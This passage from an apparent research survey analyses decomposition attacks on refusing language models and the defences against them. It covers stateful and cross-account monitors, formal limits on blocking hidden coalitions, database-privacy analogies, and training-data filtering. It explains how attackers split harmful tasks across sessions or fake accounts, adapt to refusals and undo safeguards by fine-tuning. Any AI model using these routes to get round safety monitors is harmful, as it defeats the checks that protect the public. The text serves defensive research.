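They first tested classifiers that judge each request alone. The harmful requests were pieces of the refused biology questions, and the harmless ones were pieces of questions that models normally answer. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, had an AUC of 0.60 on the pieces. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the AUC to 0.76. On jailbreaks, which try to get a forbidden answer directly, the same training raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.89.

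The simplest stateful version reads only a user's most recent requests, in a window of fewer than 100. It worked well when about half of a user's requests were harmful, but poorly when the proportion was much lower, because earlier pieces of the task had dropped out of the window. This is a practical form of the problem in La Malfa and colleagues' theorem about fixed windows.

Brown and colleagues' main defence keeps the 30 most suspicious requests from a user's whole history. After each new request, a classifier evaluates them together, and the system blocks the user if they suggest misuse. The researchers tested this defence on simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests.

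| Classifier | AUC for single requests | AUC for users, with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, trained on the attack | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger general model gained much more, probably because it is better at connecting related requests. Even at an AUC of 0.86, a random harmless user looks more suspicious than a random harmful user one time in seven. Brown and colleagues report that false positives can still rise sharply for every classifier they tried when harmful requests are a small part of a user's history. But their harmless users asked only about hazardous subjects, so ordinary customers might be easier to identify as harmless.

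The buffer works like an approximate watchman, but it selects which requests to keep by scoring each one separately. A truly ambiguous fragment looks harmless on its own, so the buffer may leave it out. The monitor also needs a stable account to link a user's requests to. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stress in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a stateful defence is reliable only if it can group the requests that belong to one attacker.

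### Matching requests across sessions

Liao and colleagues try to reconstruct that grouping from the requests themselves. Their system stores past requests. When a new one arrives, a small program retrieves the most closely related past requests, and a safety classifier judges them together with the new one.

Ordinary search programs look for similar wording or topics, so they often miss the connection between questions that serve the same purpose. Someone building a robot, for example, might ask separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. Liao and colleagues trained their retriever to match questions by purpose, even if they have little else in common. In a test with reworded questions, its ten best matches included 64.9 per cent of the related questions on average, compared with 58.8 per cent for the best of the other programs they tried.

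More retrieved questions helped the classifier recognise harmful aims. With Qwen3-8B as the classifier, the system detected 52.1 per cent of the harmful cases using one retrieved question and 74.1 per cent using five. In both tests, about 91 per cent of the cases it flagged were harmful. When the researchers supplied five questions they knew belonged to the same aim, it detected 76.8 per cent, so better retrieval alone would not have added much.

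Liao and colleagues don't report what share of harmless cases the system flagged. If the test had contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, the figures for five retrieved questions would imply a false-alarm rate of about 7 per cent. At that rate, if one case in 1,000 were harmful, about 99 per cent of the flags would be wrong.

They also tested the retriever in banks of 50,000 real user questions. Its top match belonged to the right aim about 95 per cent of the time, but this fell to about 77 per cent when they added questions that looked similar but served other aims. Across the five retrievers in the hardest test, the top match was right for 51 to 62 per cent of the harmful questions, compared with 88 to 96 per cent of the harmless ones.

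The defence therefore works least well on the questions that are most important to connect. It can also hurt honest users by combining their questions with unrelated ones and inferring a harmful plan that nobody had. A company using it would have to store and search its users' past conversations, and Liao and colleagues leave open how long the company should keep them and who should have access.

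## Queriers who pool their answers or hide their identity

A monitor that matches requests across sessions has to estimate which answers reach the same person. Database designers faced this problem as soon as they began keeping a history for each user.

Suppose the payroll office checks each new request against the answers that user has already received. Ann asks for March's total and Bob asks for April's. Neither has received another total to subtract, so the office answers both. If Ann and Bob share their answers, they can work out what the employee who left earned. Ann could also do this alone by using a second account under Bob's name.

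The office could check everyone's requests against one shared history. It would then refuse Bob even if he had never met Ann and only wanted April's total to plan a budget. A designer must therefore choose between treating all users as one coalition and trusting them not to share their answers.

### One budget, or one for each analyst

A system that uses differential privacy can make all analysts draw on the same privacy budget. This limits the total privacy loss however many of them pool their answers, but it makes them compete for the budget. *DProvDB* (Zhang and He, 2023) points out that an outside researcher who asks first can use up the budget that a company's own staff need.

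Their system gives each analyst a separate budget, which is larger for people the company trusts more. It assumes that laws or regulations forbid the analysts to share answers, but Zhang and He also work out what happens if they all do so anyway. If analyst $i$ has a budget of $\varepsilon_i$, the combined loss lies in the range

$$\max_i\varepsilon_i\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\text{pooled}}\;\le\;\sum_i\varepsilon_i.$$

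If ten analysts with budgets of 0.5 pool their answers, the total privacy loss is between 0.5 and 5. It reaches 5 if they all ask for the same count and the program draws new Laplace noise for each of them, because they can then average out the errors. A loss of 5 leaves hardly any protection.

The program can bring the loss down to the lower figure by reusing noise. Suppose Ann's budget allows an error with a standard deviation of 3, and Bob's smaller budget requires 5. If the program added separate noise to each answer, they could combine their answers and reduce the error to about 2.6. Instead, it can add noise with a standard deviation of 4 to Ann's answer and give the result to Bob. His error is then $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, as required, but Ann learns nothing new from his answer because it is just her own answer with more noise.

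Zhang and He's system keeps one noisy table for each set of attributes, such as age and education, and gives each analyst a copy with as much extra noise as their privacy budget requires. This reduces the total privacy loss only when analysts need the same table. If Ann asks about education and Bob about income, the system may have to make two tables, and the privacy losses from the two add up.

*Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release* (2026) defines a release as collusion-resistant if the privacy loss from any group pooling its answers is no more than the largest single budget in the group. *Private Lossless Multiple Release* (2025) notes that any differentially private method can come within a constant factor of this bound, and studies how to meet it without losing accuracy or privacy.

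Analysts may also want to hide their questions from each other. For example, a drug company's queries could reveal which side effect it is worried about. *Differential Privacy for the Analyst via Private Equilibrium Computation* (Hsu, Roth and Ullman, 2012) presents a method in which the answers one analyst gets barely depend on what the others ask. It protects an analyst's questions even if all the other analysts collude or register several accounts.

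### Separate budgets in web browsers

A proposed web standard called Attribution lets advertisers measure whether people who saw an advertisement later bought something, without tracking them individually. Each browser keeps a privacy budget for each advertiser, but these budgets are hard to keep separate. *Cookie Monster* (2024), which describes the accounting method behind the standard, proves that the budgets add up when advertisers collude, with an extra factor of two in some cases.

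*Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a separate budget for each advertiser can fail even when nobody colludes. One reason is that advertisers' results can influence which records are created later. A news site might show a visitor an advertisement for shoes or for hats, depending on the two shops' bids, which are based on their earlier results. The visitor's new record then carries information from the hat shop's results to the shoe shop, whose budget doesn't account for it.

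Adding an overall limit as a second safeguard causes a similar leak. Suppose many advertisers each take a first measurement and ask a follow-up question only if the result is high. The overall budget is then more likely to run out when the true figure is high, so a newcomer whose query is refused can learn something about that figure. In both cases, the extra loss can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers.

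Tholoniat and colleagues therefore recommend relying on the overall budget for privacy, because it covers information that passes between advertisers. But any website can use the system, and a malicious one can pose as many different ones. In their example, the overall budget is 4 and each advertiser may use 0.5, so eight fake advertisers could use up a person's whole budget and leave nothing for real ones.

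Their remedy limits how much of the overall budget each site can use, and how many new sites can start drawing on it after a single user action, such as a click. An attacker therefore needs real people to keep visiting its sites and gains little by inventing more names. The draft standard has adopted this method.

### Accounts are not people

Computer scientists call this use of invented identities a Sybil attack. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) asked how a computer on a network can tell whether two identities belong to different parties when no trusted authority vouches for them.

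A system could set each identity a task that uses up one participant's resources, such as a puzzle with a time limit. But someone with 50 times the computing power of the weakest legitimate participant could still pose as 50 participants. If the tests took place at different times, one computer could pass them one after another and collect any number of identities.

Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If the network accepts anyone vouched for by ten members, an attacker with ten identities can vouch for an unlimited number of others. If members don't coordinate, even an attacker with minimal resources can present a different identity to each group of ten among 100 honest members, each at a different time, and end up with ten accepted identities.

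Douceur concluded that large networks cannot in practice guarantee distinct identities without a central authority. A company that runs a language model could act as that authority or rely on another. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports that a central authority is the most common remedy in the literature, but that someone has to check each person manually or face to face. The authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

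Even perfect checks would ensure only that each person had one account. Ann and Bob could both pass and still share their answers.

### What blocking costs when the coalition is hidden

Sun and colleagues consider a language model service that receives requests for the three pieces of a harmful task from three accounts. One attacker may control all three accounts, or they may belong to three strangers with innocent projects. If the requests, their timing and the account details are the same in both cases, any defence based on them will behave the same way.

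A better classifier doesn't help, because it can identify what information each answer provides but not who will combine the answers. Checking the model's replies doesn't help either, since they would be the same whether or not someone will combine them.

The service can still stop the attacker by blocking a necessary piece, but it will also block honest users who want that piece. Sun and colleagues derive the smallest number of honest requests the service must block on average. Suppose that for piece $i$ of task $h$, $c_{hi}$ honest requests are for the same thing as the attacker's, and the service cannot tell which request is the attacker's. If it blocks the attacker's request with probability $p$, it must block each honest one with the same probability, so it blocks $c_{hi}\,p$ honest requests on average.

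The cheapest way to disrupt a task is to block the piece that the fewest honest users want. Let $d_h$ be the number of honest requests for that piece, and let $D$ be the sum of $d_h$ over all the tasks. To make every task fail with probability at least $r$, the service has to block at least $Dr$ honest requests on average. If it is willing to block only $B$, then $r$ can be at most $B/D$, and the lowest success rate it can guarantee for every task is

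$$\text{attack success}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{B}{D}\right).$$

The service can achieve this rate by choosing the cheapest piece of each task and making one random decision for the whole campaign. With probability $B/D$ it blocks every request for the chosen pieces, and otherwise it blocks nothing.

For example, suppose 3 and 5 honest users want the two pieces of one task, and 2 and 6 want the two pieces of another. Then $D=3+2=5$, so stopping both tasks for certain means blocking 5 of the 16 honest requests. If the service will block only 3 on average, each task still succeeds 40 per cent of the time.

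The formula assumes that the attacker plans every request in advance and asks for each piece once, and that no two tasks share a piece. Shared pieces would help the service, because blocking one could disrupt several tasks. The formula also assumes that the service recognises exactly what every request provides, so a real service would probably do worse.

Sun and colleagues applied the formula to 91 tasks with 365 pieces in all. With one honest request for each piece, $D$ is 91, so full protection blocks $91/365$, or 24.93 per cent, of the honest requests. If the service blocks only 1 per cent of them, the attack still succeeds about 96 per cent of the time.

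They also collected 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces, with at least ten for each piece. Full protection would block 17.54 per cent of these requests. If four-fifths of the pieces were shared between tasks, the share blocked would fall to 13.41 per cent.

#### When honest users are recognisable

The service can do much better if honest requests come from familiar accounts. Suppose all the honest requests for each piece come from one long-standing account, while the attacker uses a new account each time. The service can choose one piece from each task and block only the first request for it from any unfamiliar account. This stops every attack and blocks one honest request per task, or 91 of the 11,393 (0.80 per cent).

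If every honest user also arrives with a new account, the same rule blocks the full 17.54 per cent of honest requests. In simulations between these extremes, with honest requests spread randomly over a limited number of accounts, attackers typically still succeeded 80 per cent of the time when the rule could block only 1 per cent of honest requests. Repeated attempts remove the advantage of familiar accounts, because each decision shows an attacker what the service will allow and the service doesn't find out whether it blocked the right person.

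#### Ten policies under a strict limit

Sun and colleagues then tested ten policies, including one with no defence. They used programming tasks that two commercial models refused outright and that a weaker model could complete only by combining a stronger model's answers. A policy could block at most 1 per cent of the honest requests for the same pieces and 0.5 per cent of unrelated requests.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Honest requests for the same pieces blocked |
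|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Best practical policy within the limits | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Perfect recognition of pieces, one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% |
| Perfect recognition, a record for each account group | 100% | 0% |
| Knows who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

The last row is a theoretical reference, not one of the ten policies. The best practical policy used a language model to judge each request together with a summary of related earlier ones. Three other policies reduced attack success to about 94 per cent but slightly exceeded the 1 per cent limit, and the rest stopped no attacks. On tasks that the designers had not used to train or tune the policies, every practical policy within the limits let through at least 99 per cent of attacks.

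Four of the policies used the same small language model as a judge, and a stronger one might recognise the pieces better. But the third and fourth rows show that even perfect recognition wouldn't be enough. A policy with a separate record for each account group still misses an attacker who keeps opening new accounts, and a policy with one shared record for everyone blocks more than a fifth of honest requests.

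The researchers generated these honest requests themselves, so the test doesn't measure how many people really ask for the pieces of a harmful task. The drawbacks of any defence depend heavily on that number.

### Catching an attack spread over many accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report much better results in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. They studied AI agents that split a cyberattack across separate accounts, so that each conversation looks like ordinary engineering. At modest false-alarm rates, a monitor that read one conversation at a time caught only about 20 per cent of these attacks, although it caught nearly all those that stayed within one conversation.

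In 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding agent against about thirty targets, splitting the work into tasks that looked like routine security checks. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

Brown and colleagues' monitor does something similar while the agents are working. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score, and a second program groups the conversation with similar ones from all accounts. If a request looks suspicious, or its group contains enough moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99 per cent of requests.

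| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The gain is moderate and shrinks as harmless traffic grows. A public service would probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. An attack also counts as caught if the monitor refuses any harmful request, even if the attacker has already obtained useful answers.

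Six testers with full access to the monitor attacked it for two months. They found that it sometimes failed to group the parts of one attack, and that ambiguous conversations could stay in its memory and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design to reduce both problems, but say that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

#### Why the two papers disagree

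The main difference is the harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues used ordinary coding and web conversations, so suspicious conversations with related content were good evidence of an attack. In Sun and colleagues' study, honest users want exactly the same pieces as the attacker, so a cluster of related requests may come from several strangers with the same need.

Sun and colleagues tested an adapted version of Brown and colleagues' clustering method, and it blocked nothing under the limits they set on false alarms. This wasn't a direct test of the original system, because the adapted version used a smaller judge and monitored only requests, whereas the original also monitors what the agents do. The original's false-alarm rates were also above Sun and colleagues' limits.

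The two results are therefore compatible. Monitoring across accounts should work best when few honest users want the pieces of an attack. It is likely to work poorly in fields such as security testing, where many professionals do the same technical work as attackers.

### Licences, output checks and identity checks

Statistical agencies deal with hidden coalitions partly by limiting who can query their data. The US Census Bureau lets approved researchers use confidential records in secure data centres. The researchers swear to protect the records and face fines or prison if they disclose them. They can take results away only after a disclosure review.

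Reviewers can catch combinations that would be missed by checking each researcher's history separately. If Ann's project had already taken out March's payroll total, a reviewer could refuse Bob's request to take out April's, or ask him to use a rounded figure. Approved researchers are few enough for staff to discuss what each one needs. The oath and the penalties also give Ann and Bob a reason not to share anything the reviewer missed.

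This protection slows research and excludes people who cannot get a project approved. It also means staff know what every researcher is studying. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a few specialists using tax or health records, but they would be much harder to justify for everyone who asks a chatbot a question.

AI companies have started to require identity checks for some of their more capable or sensitive services. In 2025, OpenAI began verifying organisations that wanted to use some of its advanced models through its API. In 2026, it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified users more freedom to use its models for security work.

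Identity checks make new accounts harder to get, which limits repeated attempts and gives a monitor a longer history for each person. Attackers can still borrow or steal a verified account. The checks also let the company connect a real name to years of questions, perhaps about an illness or a legal problem. People without accepted documents lose access, and independent researchers may too if the company also asks for an employer's backing.

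Sun and colleagues mention another option, privacy-preserving credentials, which could let someone prove that they have only one account without revealing their name. The company could then keep a history for each person while knowing less about who they are, but it still couldn't tell whether two people were sharing answers.

A company can also restrict what users do with a model's help. Sun and colleagues suggest limited permissions, restricted tools and sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running programs. For example, a company could let a verified security tester use an agent only on her employer's systems. That would make it harder to use the agent in someone else's attack, even if the company couldn't identify the whole coalition. But the tester would need permission for each new system, and a student without an employer might get no access at all.

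## Which tools and limits carry over to refusing models

Identity checks and restricted tools control who can use a model's answers. Most of the older tools instead limit what the answers reveal, and rely on features of databases and documents that a refusing model may not have. Asking the same four questions about each guardian shows how they differ.

| Case | What the guardian protects | Who else holds pieces | What the guardian can see | What honest users lose |
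|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical database | Values in known records | People who know some of the records | Every query, but not who shares answers | Exact answers, or some answers altogether |
| Census tables | Individual responses | Neighbours and sellers of personal data | Its own tables, but not what readers add to them | Detail about small areas |
| Military database | Labelled facts and the links between them | People who observe the units | Each user's clearance and queries | Some harmless records, and sometimes correct data |
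| Classified compilation | A relationship between unclassified items | Anyone who reads the items | Documents inside the government | The finished compilation |
| Freedom-of-information release | A secret that the record might help complete | Foreign services, reporters and earlier requesters | Its own past releases, if it tracks them | Public records |
| Refusing model | An open-ended set of harmful abilities | Libraries, websites and other models | Requests and replies on its own service | Help with legitimate work that needs the same pieces |

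Unlike a payroll office, which can list every salary it protects, a model developer can't list every harmful thing that somebody might do with its model's help. Many of the pieces of information they would need are also in textbooks, whereas nobody outside the payroll office has the whole list of salaries. A user whom the model refuses can try a library or another company's model, but someone whom the payroll office refuses may have nowhere else to ask. The developer can therefore protect only the help that its model adds to those other sources, which is harder to measure than a salary.

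### Filters, histories and refusals

A minimum query size has no useful counterpart for a model. It helps protect a database because the smallest query sets reveal the most. A harmful request to a model, however, is easiest for a filter to recognise when it is complete, and looks more harmless when split into smaller pieces.

Filters that judge one request at a time are still worth keeping because they stop people who ask directly, but they do little against decomposed queries. Glukhov and colleagues had a safety classifier check every request and reply, and decomposition attacks of about six exchanges triggered it only 0.03 to 0.34 times each on average. These attacks leaked more than jailbreaks in all four comparisons, though one of the four differences could easily be chance. A filter that reads replies also has to hold each reply back until it has finished checking it, since a service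 can't recall text that a user has already seen.

History auditing carries over, but without the exact test that makes it reliable for totals. A database auditor can use elimination to determine whether the answers isolate one person's value. No similar calculation can determine whether a set of replies completes a harmful task, so a monitor has to rely on judgement. In one of the tests by Sun and colleagues, a language model could catch every set of requests that completed a harmful task only by also flagging 48.3 per cent of the sets that did not.

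A better judge would reduce those errors, but the service would still block more honest requests than necessary because it must decide before seeing the whole sequence. Even with perfect recognition of the pieces and one history for all users, it had to block 22.35 per cent of honest requests for the same pieces. Blocking 17.12 per cent would have been enough if it could have seen the whole sequence first.

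American courts considered a similar problem in *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), which Quist describes. A reporter asked for the resource ratings of all 168 major combat units, and an Army regulation listed any single unit's ratings as unclassified. The trial court ordered the Army to release all the ratings, and pointed out that different people could have asked for one unit each. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt early and refused, and it won on appeal.

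That reply is plausible for the Army because few people ask for a combat unit's ratings, but it is much less plausible for a public model when many honest users want the same pieces of information. History auditing is therefore most useful within one account, or across accounts when the pieces are unusual.

Making refusals uninformative is mostly unnecessary for models, because a model's decision to refuse usually depends on the conversation, which the user already knows, and not on secret data. La Malfa and colleagues accordingly assume that refusing every message can never complete a harmful task.

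That assumption can fail if a user proposes several designs and the model discusses all but the correct one. The government's lawsuit against *The Progressive* similarly confirmed Morland's account. Biskup and Weibert's remedy also works here. The model should refuse to assess any design of that kind, whether or not it is correct.

Refusals do give attackers another kind of information by showing which requests get through. Sun and colleagues simulated an attacker who learned only from whether the service allowed each request. This attacker's median success rate was 99.4 per cent, compared with 47.2 per cent for one who never adapted.

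A simulatable auditor would make this easier, since anyone who knew its procedure could predict its refusals without sending a request. This is harmless in a database where every permitted set of answers is safe. A model's filter doesn't guarantee that, so its developer has a reason to keep the procedure secret.

### Noise and budgets

Adding noise, as databases do, does not carry over to most model answers. If a clinic publishes a count of 43 patients instead of 40, a statistician can still use it. But a slightly wrong answer to a nurse's question about a dose may be dangerous, and a program with one wrong line may not run.

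Glukhov and colleagues propose a leakage measure that counts only increases in an attacker's confidence in a forbidden answer. By this measure, a reply that convinces the attacker of something false is safe. A developer could therefore meet a limit on leakage by giving false replies, but honest users would receive them too, as they would from a censor that lies.

Glukhov and colleagues' filter refuses at random by returning blank replies. A blank reply misleads nobody, but an attacker may need only one real reply. If each request has a one in ten chance of a real reply, someone who asks for the same fact 20 times has an 88 per cent chance of getting it at least once.

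A cumulative budget carries over to refusing models only as a rough limit. Unlike differential privacy's guarantee, this limit holds only against attackers whose prior knowledge the developer has allowed for.

A company could still limit how many detailed questions an account may ask about a hazardous subject. That would slow an attacker down and give a monitor more time to notice. It would also stop a virologist in the middle of a project, and an attacker might still learn enough to do harm before reaching the limit.

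Differential privacy can also limit how much any one document influences a model during training. This protects a person whose details appear in a single document, but it does little to hide a technique that many documents describe. If $\varepsilon=0.1$ for each document, the guarantee for a technique described in 100 documents is only $\varepsilon=10$, which is almost no protection.

### What the model adds to public sources

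The test in section 1.7(e) of the classification order is whether a compilation reveals an "additional" relationship. This test carries over to models better than any of the database tools. The equivalent test for a model is how much its help adds to what the user could get from public sources.

Quist's standard protects expert judgement but not labour alone. A model that copies ten public facts into a list therefore adds nothing worth protecting, but it may add a great deal if it picks the two reliable methods out of ten published ones and explains how to combine them.

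In *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987), the Pentagon had classified bulletins listing its technical reports. An appeals court accepted that a compilation could be secret but sent the case back for more facts, including whether a significant number of the entries were already in a catalogue that public libraries held.

A developer can more directly measure what a model's answers add by comparing an attacker's confidence before and after receiving them, as Glukhov and colleagues do. The comparison would be fairer if the simulated attacker had a search engine both times, since a real attacker would have one.

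The result also depends on the user. Quist's keystone principle assumes an expert reader, who may gain little from a model's reply. A novice could gain much more from the same reply. The developer therefore has to state which users it is worried about, as well as which ability it wants to protect.

Outside review should work better for models than it has for mosaic claims, because an independent tester can run a model with and without a safeguard, while a judge can't test what a foreign intelligence service would infer from a document. The tester still needs access and a specific claim to test. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material out of their training data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Without those details, an outsider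 has little to test, like a judge given a vague affidavit.

### Which impossibility results apply

A theorem applies to refusing models only if its assumptions hold for them. Some of the results are already about models, some offer only an analogy, and others don't apply.

| Result | Standing for refusing models | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| No stateless model can be both perfectly safe and useful | Proved for models | The same request can be harmless in one conversation and complete a harmful task in another |
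| Checking a new request may take $2^N$ tests | Proved for models | Nothing indicates which combinations are harmful |
| Stopping a hidden coalition means blocking honest users | Proved for models | Honest requests look the same as the attacker's |
| Limiting leakage limits usefulness | Proved for models | The developer can state the forbidden question and what attackers may already know |
| One tracker can open a whole database | Analogy only | Exact answers that add and subtract |
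| Auditing yes-or-no totals is coNP-hard | Analogy only | Fixed yes-or-no values, and a formal rule for what the answers imply |
| The general inference problem is unsolvable | Analogy only | Chains of reasoning of unlimited length |
| Accurate answers to many queries allow reconstruction | Does not apply | Numerical answers, with bounded error, about a fixed secret |
| A large network can't guarantee distinct identities | Does not apply | No central authority |

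The results proved for models describe simplified services, and a real service may not fit them. For example, the theorem about stateless models does not cover attacks that include a plainly harmful step, and many of the attacks that Pramod and colleagues tested included one. La Malfa and colleagues point out that their game also covers attackers who coordinate fully, because it can treat them as a single attacker. The model would then have to receive all their messages as a single history.

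If the model can't link the messages, the limit that Sun and colleagues derived applies instead. It holds even if the service computes summaries or classifier scores from the requests, or trains its model further on them, so more computing power doesn't help.

The proof that auditing is coNP-hard applies to databases. It does not carry over to language models because no agreed rule determines what a set of written replies implies, so there is no equivalent problem to prove hard. The analogy is still a reason to doubt that a monitor can check every combination, but the bound of $2^N$ tests is better evidence because it was proved for models.

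The claim that the general inference problem is unsolvable carries over less well, because it depends on chains of reasoning with no limit on their length. The conversations La Malfa and colleagues consider have a fixed number of messages and a finite set of possible replies, so a program could in principle check every possible conversation, although in practice there are far too many.

Dinur and Nissim's theorems don't carry over to refusing models. They assume that the secret is a fixed row of bits and that each answer is a number within a known distance of the truth. The ability to carry out a harmful task and a written explanation don't fit those assumptions, so the theorems don't show that every useful model must leak dangerous knowledge.

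The database tools and limits carry over if a company connects a chatbot to its payroll and lets it answer questions about totals, because the chatbot is then another way to query a statistical database. Trackers work as they did in the 1970s, and reconstruction also works if the chatbot gives enough accurate answers.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

Raising the label of one component carries over to models in two forms. A developer can refuse one necessary piece to everybody, as Sun and colleagues' ideal service does, or try to build a model that never learns it. The limits proved for models all assume that the model can supply the missing piece, so they don't cover a model that never learned it.

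Removing material from a language model's training data is different from teaching the finished model to refuse, because a refusal leaves the knowledge in place. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps of extra training can usually undo earlier safeguards.

They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on text about all subjects, including biology, with and without a filter. The filter used a list of terms from papers on hazardous biology. Its strong version dropped every document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. A weaker version used a classifier in the final stage to keep documents that were probably harmless. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed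 for training.

The researchers tested the models on biology questions that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original four-choice test, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance level on that version, and filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

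The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of hazardous biology text. That was more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, but did not restore the knowledge the filter had removed.

O'Brien and colleagues also added documents with incorrect biology to the last stage of training, much as a censor might lie. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions.

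#### Removing words instead of documents

Dropping whole documents also removes harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, too few for a useful test of dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology.

The largest filtered model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology but no worse in other subjects. Restoring their medical knowledge took 13 times as much text as restoring it in a model that had learned medicine and then gone through a leading "unlearning" procedure.

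The filter became more effective as the models grew. This is encouraging, but commercial models are much larger than any in the experiment. It may also be easier to separate medicine from biology than to separate a dangerous technique from the research around it.

A model without medical knowledge can still learn to recognise and refuse medical questions. After refusal training, the model with medical tokens filtered out of its earlier training data refused these questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. But the filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who removed a whole field might find it hard to make the model treat one branch differently from another.

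The mosaic effect also occurs in training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents. A filter that looks for documents about a hazardous subject could miss similar fragments. Some text may also improve a dangerous ability without containing dangerous knowledge. The developer, like Quist's classification officer, must find the revealing component before anyone combines it with the rest.

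Developers do not yet routinely tailor training-data filters to individual harms. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexually explicit content and personal data in one new model's training text, but leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work.

#### When the user supplies the missing text

A model can use information it never learned if somebody includes it in a request or lets the model search for it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. Models trained on filtered data did well when they could read the abstract. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous material, stopped them from using the abstract. No combination of safeguards held up when a model was both trained further and given the abstract.

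O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little, because a person who can find the text can read it without a model. This is convincing when one abstract contains the whole answer, as in their test, but less so when the answer depends on comparing twenty papers. Filtering removes facts, but the model may still be able to select and combine the facts that a user gives it, and Quist thought this expert work could justify protecting a compilation.

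A company that runs its own model can make use of the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping hazardous knowledge in a separate database and letting the model consult it only for trusted users. A virologist with verified access could then get full answers from a model that had never learned the material. The company would protect a specific set of documents with ordinary access controls, as administrators of a military database do when they raise the label of one table.
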